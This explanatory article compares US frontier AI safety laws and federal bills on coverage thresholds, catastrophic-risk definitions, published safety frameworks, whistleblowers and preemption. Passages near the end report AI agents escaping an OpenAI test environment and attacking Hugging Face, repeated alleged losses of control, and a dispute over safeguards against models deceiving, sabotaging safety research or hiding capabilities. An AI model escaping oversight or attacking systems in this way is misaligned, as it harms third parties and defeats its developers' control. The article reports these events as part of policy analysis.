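# Federal frontier AI bills compared: safety disclosure, whistleblower protection and the preemption of state law

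## The laws and bills in dispute

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. All three require the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Congress had not passed a similar law by early December 2026, but its members have written several bills. Most of the argument about these bills is over what developers should have to disclose and whether states may keep their own rules once a federal rule exists.

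### What a frontier model is

A system like ChatGPT is built on a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text, images and computer code through it and adjusting the weights. Training takes weeks or months and so much computing power that only a few companies can pay for it. Lawmakers who wanted to single out the most powerful models chose to count the arithmetic operations used in training. California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations in total, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A data center with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach that total.

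Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* traces the number to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the 2026 House bills use the same number.

A computation threshold is useful because developers know the figure in advance, even though computation itself isn't what people fear. A model's capabilities become clear only after it has been built and tested, but a company has to budget for computing before training starts. California's definition of a frontier developer therefore includes companies that have begun a training run and intend to pass the threshold, as well as those that have finished one. The threshold also exempts universities and small firms without the need to list them by name. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also exceed a separate size threshold.

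But the count is an imperfect proxy for danger, because better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions. Brookings also reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", where companies train to just under the threshold to escape the law. That is possible, but a company competing to have the best model would be giving up considerable capability to avoid duties that mostly involve publishing information.

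### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much tougher. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a capability known as a "kill switch". It would also have put obligations on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules. Industry fought the bill hard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

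The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), sought to put the report's recommendations into law, and it too focuses on transparency. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

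The law sets no safety standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis legislators had before them on 11 September 2025, says the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but does not prescribe how well they must do it. If a developer's tests show that its new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, SB 53 does not forbid releasing it. The developer must have said in its framework how it sets its danger thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one, it must then do what it said, and it may not make materially false statements about either. The law therefore binds each company to its own promises, and a broken promise can now bring a civil penalty. This also gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise little, and Brookings lists a drift toward boilerplate among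 the open questions about the law.

An earlier version went further. The committee's analysis records what Wiener gave up to meet the opposition's concerns:

- independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, which fell to $1 million;
- whistleblower protection for contractors;
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models that a developer uses only internally, which now reach the state as confidential summaries.

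Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The committee warned that some positions might predate the latest amendments. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

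### New York and Illinois

New York was considering its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, at the same time. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties resemble those in SB 53. CSIS found that the RAISE Act, like SB 53, initially required outside evaluation, but the requirement was removed before signature.

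Illinois's SB 315, which cleared the legislature in the spring of 2026 and became law in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The other two states had dropped audits from their bills, California less than a year before SB 315 passed. CSIS reads the history of all these bills as a sorting process in which the strictest versions fail and the ones closest to existing company practice pass. Illinois fits that reading only partly, because a mandatory outside audit goes beyond what most developers had volunteered for.

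### The federal texts

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, is the narrowest and oldest of the federal proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House has a matching bill. It would bar companies from retaliating against AI workers who report dangers or violations of law. It had not become law by early December 2026.

The Great American AI Act is the broadest of the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page text on 4 June 2026. It ranges from workforce training to advance notice of layoffs caused by AI. Its frontier provisions closely track the three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also require large developers to hire independent verification organizations, private bodies licensed by the government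 to judge whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

This text is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate to collect objections before they commit themselves to a bill. It has no bill number or assigned committee, and neither chamber can vote on it. Its sponsors called it "the start of a serious national conversation", and that conversation did produce something.

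On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia joined them. In the announcement (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), Peters said he had backed the June draft so that it could lead to a better bill. Subramanyam called the result "not perfect" and only a first step.

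The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record from early September, shows no action after the day the bill was introduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill by the end of November and that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

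### How federal law displaces state law

The two sponsors disagree mainly about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes valid federal law supreme over state law and binds state judges to it.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute which state rules it overrides. Without such a provision, a court may still find conflict preemption, either because nobody could obey both laws at once or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A court may also find field preemption if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room to regulate, as the Supreme Court has held for the radiation safety of nuclear power plants.

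Conflict preemption is already part of the AI dispute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

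For frontier safety laws, though, the express preemption clause matters most, because a company can nearly always obey two laws that both require it to publish something. If Congress passed a disclosure law without addressing state law, SB 53 would probably survive most of a conflict preemption challenge, and developers would file under both laws. Anyone who wants to displace the state laws therefore needs Congress to preempt them expressly, and the exact wording determines how much state law is displaced.

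The minimum wage illustrates the ways Congress can preempt state law. The current system is floor preemption: Congress set a national minimum of $7.25 an hour from 2009 and let states require more. A state with a $15 minimum keeps it, but a $5 state minimum does not excuse an employer from paying the federal rate. Under ceiling preemption, $7.25 would be the most any state could require, so the $15 law would be invalid. A moratorium would bar states from enforcing any minimum wage law for a fixed number of years, whether or not Congress had set a wage of its own. A savings clause lists the state laws that a preemption clause leaves in force. A federal wage ceiling might, for instance, exempt state rules on tips.

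All of these devices have appeared in the AI debate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft combined a three-year moratorium on one class of state laws with a federal rule. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling on state rules for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Its savings clauses exempt matters such as protections for minors and the state's own purchasing. Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn the ceiling into a floor. California also uses preemption in SB 53, which overrides any frontier AI rules that its cities and counties might write.

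Unlike a minimum wage, a floor for AI safety needs someone to judge which law protects people more. Anyone can see that $15 is more than $7.25. It is much harder to say whether a law that requires incident reports within 72 hours, but defines incidents narrowly, protects people more than a law with a longer deadline and a broader definition.

### What lapses in January

Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law by 4 December 2026. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Congress has worked on two other measures related to AI, but neither sets disclosure rules for model developers. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reported that President Trump signed a permitting law on 3 December that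 will make new data centers plan to pay for the extra electricity they need. Congressional leaders had also agreed to attach limits on AI chip sales to China to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland), but that bill had yet to pass.

The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill gets a new number and starts over in committee. Each Congress also reuses old bill numbers. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the last Congress's H.R. 9248, on trains that block road crossings, as dead, while the current H.R. 9248 concerns permits for recreation projects. H.R. 9925 and S. 1792 will lapse too unless Congress moves very quickly in December. The Great American AI Act has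 no formal status, so it cannot lapse.

Democrats won control of both chambers of the 120th Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto from Trump, and Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects a push on frontier model safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

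The state laws do not depend on the federal bills. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the bills lapse.

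## Which developers and which dangers the rules cover

The three state laws and the two House texts all first test whether a general-purpose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. They then sort developers by financial criteria, which differ considerably between the texts.

| Text | Who has any duties | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Any frontier developer | Over $500 million gross revenue in the previous calendar year |
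| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Any frontier developer, for models with a link to New York | Over $500 million gross revenue in the previous calendar year |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Any frontier developer | A revenue test much like that of the Great American AI Act |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Frontier developers with over $50 million gross revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $500 million gross revenue in the previous calendar year |
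| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Any frontier developer | Large: over $50 million gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

The California row is based on the statute as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York row is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced most of the RAISE Act's original text. The Illinois row is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

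Gross revenue is everything a company takes in before costs, including sales unrelated to AI. California, New York and both House texts also count affiliates' revenue, so a corporation usually can't avoid the rules by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

Amendments raised California's size test from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's first RAISE Act used a cost test instead, covering only models whose computing cost more than $100 million. The final version follows California, but it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and the work of Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

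The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the only one of the five known to count developers' spending. This includes money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company's accountants classify it. Developers in the lowest tier would have to publish model reports and report incidents. Those in the large tier would also have to publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit, and those in the very large tier would need a licensed verifier as well.

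### Three invented companies

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each trained a frontier model. Alder takes in $20 billion a year and spends $30 billion a year on AI. Birch takes in $200 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past 36 months. Cedar takes in $10 million a year but, with its investors' backing, has spent $3 billion on AI over the same period.

The FRONTIER Act measures revenue over 36 months too. If sales have been steady, Alder's total is $60 billion, Birch's is $600 million and Cedar's is $30 million.

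| Company | SB 53 | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Large | Large | Very large |
| Birch | Lower tier | Lower tier | Large |
| Cedar | Lower tier | Not covered | Lowest tier |

The spending test affects Birch the most. The FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer immediately, while California will not do so until its revenue more than doubles.

None of these laws or bills would impose the heavier duties on Cedar, and the June draft would not have covered it at all. Cedar's spending, a hundred times what it has earned, is high enough for a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but its revenue is below the bill's $50 million minimum. Cedar would still have to provide the basic model report and incident reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. However, under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations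 of those duties only from large developers.

That result is strange, because a size test spares small companies the cost of compliance, and a company that has spent $3 billion on AI can afford an auditor. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes so that the upper tier applies to "well-resourced frontier developers", which Cedar is on any ordinary reading. The department could reasonably suggest a spending test with no revenue minimum.

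The FRONTIER Act would also put some companies in its lowest tier that California's SB 53 classifies as large frontier developers. For example, a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that trained one frontier model for $400 million would stay in the lowest tier until its AI spending over 36 months reached $1 billion.

Status can also change faster under the federal bill, because a company must recalculate its 36-month revenue on the first day of every month. One extra $25 million contract would bring Cedar's 36-month revenue to $55 million and make it a large developer. Under SB 53, a company's revenue in one calendar year determines its status for the next.

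### What counts as catastrophic risk

California, New York and both House texts set the same threshold for the dangers a covered company must assess: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet that threshold.

The harm must also occur in one of a few listed ways. New York copied California's list, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two definitions as the same. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, changed several phrases, and the July bill reversed some of those changes.

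| Element | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the harm | The developer's activity will "materially contribute" to it | The harm comes "as a result of" the model | Same as SB 53 |
| Single incident | Required | Not required | Required |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Assistance "that is not publicly available" with the same weapons | Same as the June draft, plus cyber weapons |
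| Conduct without meaningful human oversight | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Same | Same |
| Evading control | Control by the developer or user | Same | Same |
| Exclusions | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute; loss of share value | Lawful federal activity | Same as SB 53 |

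Both weapons phrases fit the advice of California's expert working group, which told lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. California's phrase measures that risk by how good the model's help is, while the federal phrase measures it by whether people could get the help elsewhere.

SB 53 covers the risk from a new model that coaches amateurs through making a nerve agent, even if a rival has already released a downloadable model that does the same. The coaching is expert-level assistance, and California's exclusion for public information applies only when the information is available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Under the House texts, the developer could argue that the rival's release made the help publicly available. Each dangerous release would then make the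 next one easier to excuse. The FRONTIER Act repeats California's exclusion, including its limit, and a court might read the exclusion and the definition together. But an exclusion can only narrow a definition, so the developer could still make the argument.

The FRONTIER Act mentions cyber weapons, which fills a gap in California's SB 53. If a criminal used a model to write malicious software and then shut down a power grid with it, directing every step himself, the attack would probably fall outside SB 53's definition, even if many people died. SB 53's weapons clause doesn't mention cyber weapons, and its cyberattack clause covers only a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act would cover the model's help if that help wasn't publicly available. However, the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", which could cause trouble because security professionals use attack software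 to test their own systems.

The definitions also cover accidents poorly. If a model that sets drug doses for a hospital chain made an error and killed 60 patients in one night, nearly everyone would call it a catastrophe. But murder and assault generally require intent or something close to it, which a miscalculation lacks. Unless the model had also evaded someone's control, the deaths would probably fall outside the definitions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and both House texts.

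### Slow harm and models kept inside the company

The words "single incident" matter most when harm builds up gradually. Suppose a model, without supervision, runs an online fraud that takes $20,000 from each of 60,000 people over a year. The total is $1.2 billion, and the conduct would be theft by false pretense if a human did it. The June draft covers this. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, coverage depends on whether the whole campaign counts as one incident, and none of them defines "incident". A prosecutor would argue that one model ran one scheme, and the developer would answer that there were 60,000 separate thefts, each far below $1 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum found the "single incident" wording in all three state laws, including Illinois's, so this dispute could arise under each of them.

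Even without those words, the law would exclude most diffuse harm. Job losses, manipulated elections and damage to users' mental health are not on the list of things a model must do for the harm to count, however many people they affect. The Assembly committee's analysis describes labor disruption and dependence on a few AI suppliers as systemic risks of frontier models, but SB 53 does not address them. This is a defensible choice for a law about sudden disasters, provided the law is not treated as covering all the harm AI can do.

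California, New York and the FRONTIER Act do not count a fall in share value as damage. If a cyberattack by an unsupervised model did $100 million of damage to a bank's systems and cut its market value by $2 billion, only the $100 million would count. The June draft counted intangible property and did not exclude share losses, so the bank's shareholders could have argued that the risk was catastrophic.

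Models that a company keeps for its own use are better covered. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all refer to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so harm from an unreleased model could qualify, for example if the model escaped its developer's control and attacked a hospital network. The June draft required only that the harm result from a frontier model, so it also covered internal use.

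An internal model can still fall outside New York's law because of its location. A company that trains and runs a model entirely in Texas, for its own engineers there, has no link to New York until someone operates or deploys the model in the state. The FRONTIER Act sets a looser condition, that a foundation model be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer might claim that a model still in its own lab is neither, but that claim would probably fail because other sections of the bill expressly cover internal use.

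### Is computation a good enough proxy?

Governor Newsom raised the main objection to compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee reproduces, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He said a law aimed only at the largest models could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

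Better training methods make a fixed computation threshold less reliable each year. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A company could then build an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the threshold computation and have no obligations under any of the five texts. The actual rate could be faster or slower, but the committee accepts that the computation needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall.

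SB 53, the RAISE Act and the House texts count later fine-tuning and other significant modifications together with the original training run, so a company can't stay under the computation threshold by splitting one long run into several short ones. But they don't mention the computation used to create another model whose answers serve as training data. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, can give a small model much of a large model's ability at far lower cost.

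One argument for a computation threshold is that it is practical. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell early if they are covered, how simple the coverage test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computation does reasonably well on the last two. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would force many small developers to run expensive weapons-related tests of their models just to prove that the law doesn't cover them.

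The second part of the reply rests on the committee's view that most AI progress comes from scaling, or putting more resources into training. If that is right, a new danger should usually appear first in a very large model. Governments would then receive reports about it before smaller developers catch up, and could lower the threshold in time. This is a good argument for using computation as a first filter, but it works only if somebody is able to lower the threshold, so it gives little support for fixing the number permanently.

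The European Union's AI Act sets a default threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but regulators can also consider a model's test results, energy use or reach, such as whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the threshold. California's working group pointed to this design and urged policymakers to keep the power to change both what the threshold measures and where it is set.

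California's law is less flexible. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but amendments replaced that power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, which can recommend broader or narrower coverage. New York's new AI office will report every year from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise its computation, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them will sometimes make sense, because inflation pushes up revenue and spending, and cheaper chips may bring ordinary models past 10^26 operations.

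But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that capture the models and developers posing catastrophic risk, taking "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the computation threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the official would have to ask Congress to lower it. Even the required review every two years considers only whether to increase the thresholds. Congress could fix this by replacing "increase" with "adjust", though developers would then be less certain of staying outside the law.

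### Faulty references and missing words

The sponsors' text of the FRONTIER Act, dated 22 July 2026, the day before they introduced it, has incorrect cross-references in its definitions. The definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)" for the computing test, and the provision allowing thresholds to be raised refers to subsections (k), (l), (o) and (v). Section 2 has no such subsections, because its definitions are numbered (1) to (22).

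The letters match the definition numbers by position in the alphabet. L is the 12th letter, and definition 12 is "frontier model"; O corresponds to definition 15, "large frontier developer", and V to definition 22, "very large frontier developer". The drafters probably changed letters to numbers and forgot to update the references. They also tell the Under Secretary to consider how new thresholds would affect companies subject to "sections 5 and 6", although the transparency duties are in section 4 and section 6 only makes the tiers cumulative. A court would very likely recognize these as drafting errors.

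The threshold appears in that copy as "10✖26", which is 260 if read as multiplication. This may just be an error in the electronic file, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives 10²⁶.

The definition of an affiliate could change which developers count as large. California's SB 53 includes any company that controls the developer "directly or indirectly", while both House texts describe only control "through an intermediary". Suppose Alder owned Cedar outright, with no holding company between them. Under SB 53, Alder's $20 billion would count toward Cedar's revenue and make Cedar a large developer. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act could exclude Alder's revenue, and Cedar would stay in the lowest tier.

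The House texts also omit a requirement in California's definition of a frontier developer, that the company itself "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold. Because "intends" is missing, a company halfway through its first big training run could argue that it has no frontier model yet. A court might reject that argument, because the bill also covers companies that have "initiated the training" of one. Because "has used" is missing, a startup that downloads and slightly modifies someone else's frontier model might count as a frontier developer too.

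## Published safety frameworks and model reports

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish two kinds of documents. The frontier AI framework is a standing document that covers all of a company's frontier models, while each transparency report covers a single release.

### What goes into a framework

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics. The statute, in AGORA's copy, lists them in this order:

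1. how the company builds national, international and industry standards into its plan;
2. the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the safeguards it applies when its assessments call for them;
4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. how it uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
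6. when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report;
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes staff follow the plan;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

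Alder, the invented company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, has a lot of freedom in what it writes about outside parties. It could write that independent biologists test every new model for help with weapons before release, that it hires outside testers when it sees fit, or that it never hires them. Each of these describes an approach. But Alder can't skip the topic, because the law penalizes a developer that fails to publish a compliant document.

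Alder must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days from the change to publish the new text and a justification, so the public may not learn of the change until a month later. Suppose Alder drops the biologists on 1 March, releases an untested model on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. Alder would argue that it followed the plan in force on the day of release. The attorney general would answer that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, which on 10 March was still the old one. The text doesn't settle the point, but the attorney general has the better argument, since otherwise a company could excuse a breach by claiming afterwards that it had already changed its framework.

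### What comes out with each model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents are the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Cedar, the invented startup with little revenue and $3 billion of AI spending, could therefore release a very capable model without mentioning catastrophic risk in its report.

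Large developers' model reports must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developers took to follow the framework. Developers can include these summaries in a system card, the technical document they usually publish with a new model.

A model counts as released when the company gives it to someone outside, unless the main purpose is development or testing. A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that stays in-house, however long the company uses it. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can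 read how a company says it manages internal risk but not what its assessments found.

Companies may also redact parts of what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. They don't have to send that text to the state, so an investigator would need some reason to ask for it.

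SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers blog posts and television interviews as well as official documents.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. Now a large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue for it.

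The case is fairly simple to prove. If Alder promised to have biologists test every model and then released one without the test, the attorney general needs to show only the promise and the breach. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous, that it hurt anyone or that outside testing is good practice, which experts could argue about for years. If Alder also told reporters that the biologists had tested the model, that would be a separate violation.

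The ban on misleading statements excuses a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, but the penalty for breaking a framework has no such exception. A company that made an honest mistake about what its framework required could therefore be cleared of misleading the public and still be liable for the breach. OpenAI faced almost exactly this question within six weeks of the law taking effect.

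### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to classify risk. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

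The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, to guard against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It interpreted its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

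The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's argument is weakest where it depends on the system card. A company may narrow its framework, but SB 53 then requires it to publish the modified framework and a justification. OpenAI therefore had to publish both if the card changed the rule. If the card only explained what the rule had always meant, OpenAI would have to show that the framework's wording supports that meaning.

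The disagreement over autonomy is harder for the state to win because SB 53 doesn't require a developer's assessments to be sound. A company that promises to rely on its experts' judgment and then does so has kept its promise, even if the experts are wrong.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

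The episode does show publication working as intended, because outsiders could compare the promise with the system card within days. SB 53 is only partly responsible for this. The legislature itself found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all predate the law. SB 53 added a possible penalty, which gives a company good reason to take a watchdog's complaint seriously.

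### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California's first big case against a frontier developer arose from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that he served a subpoena on 29 September and that the state is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

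The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models.

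Those accusations sound like SB 53, yet the caption cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. But the older laws have clear advantages for the state:

- SB 53 penalizes the breach of a published framework, so breaking an internal policy that never became part of the framework doesn't count.
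- Its ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, and a false claim about the security of a test environment may or may not be about a risk that large.
- Its only remedy for these violations is a civil penalty. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

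SB 53 states that its duties come on top of those in other laws, so Bonta gives nothing up by using them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, he had said the company looked forward to giving Bonta's office information. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

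The complaint alleges that OpenAI also told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can still contest this allegation. If the number is right, SB 53's publication rules would not have made it public. A framework describes a company's methods, a transparency report covers released models, and the confidential summaries cover risk assessments, but none of them has to include a count of such incidents.

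### Weak promises and the Anthropic test

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it is honest about the plan. This is the main objection to the law. A precise promise exposes the company to liability with every model release, while a vague one creates almost no risk. Alder's lawyers would much prefer "we use outside testers where appropriate" to a promise about biologists, and they could cite the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint as a real example of the risk.

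A company can also weaken a promise after making it. Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety plan it first published in 2023, when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

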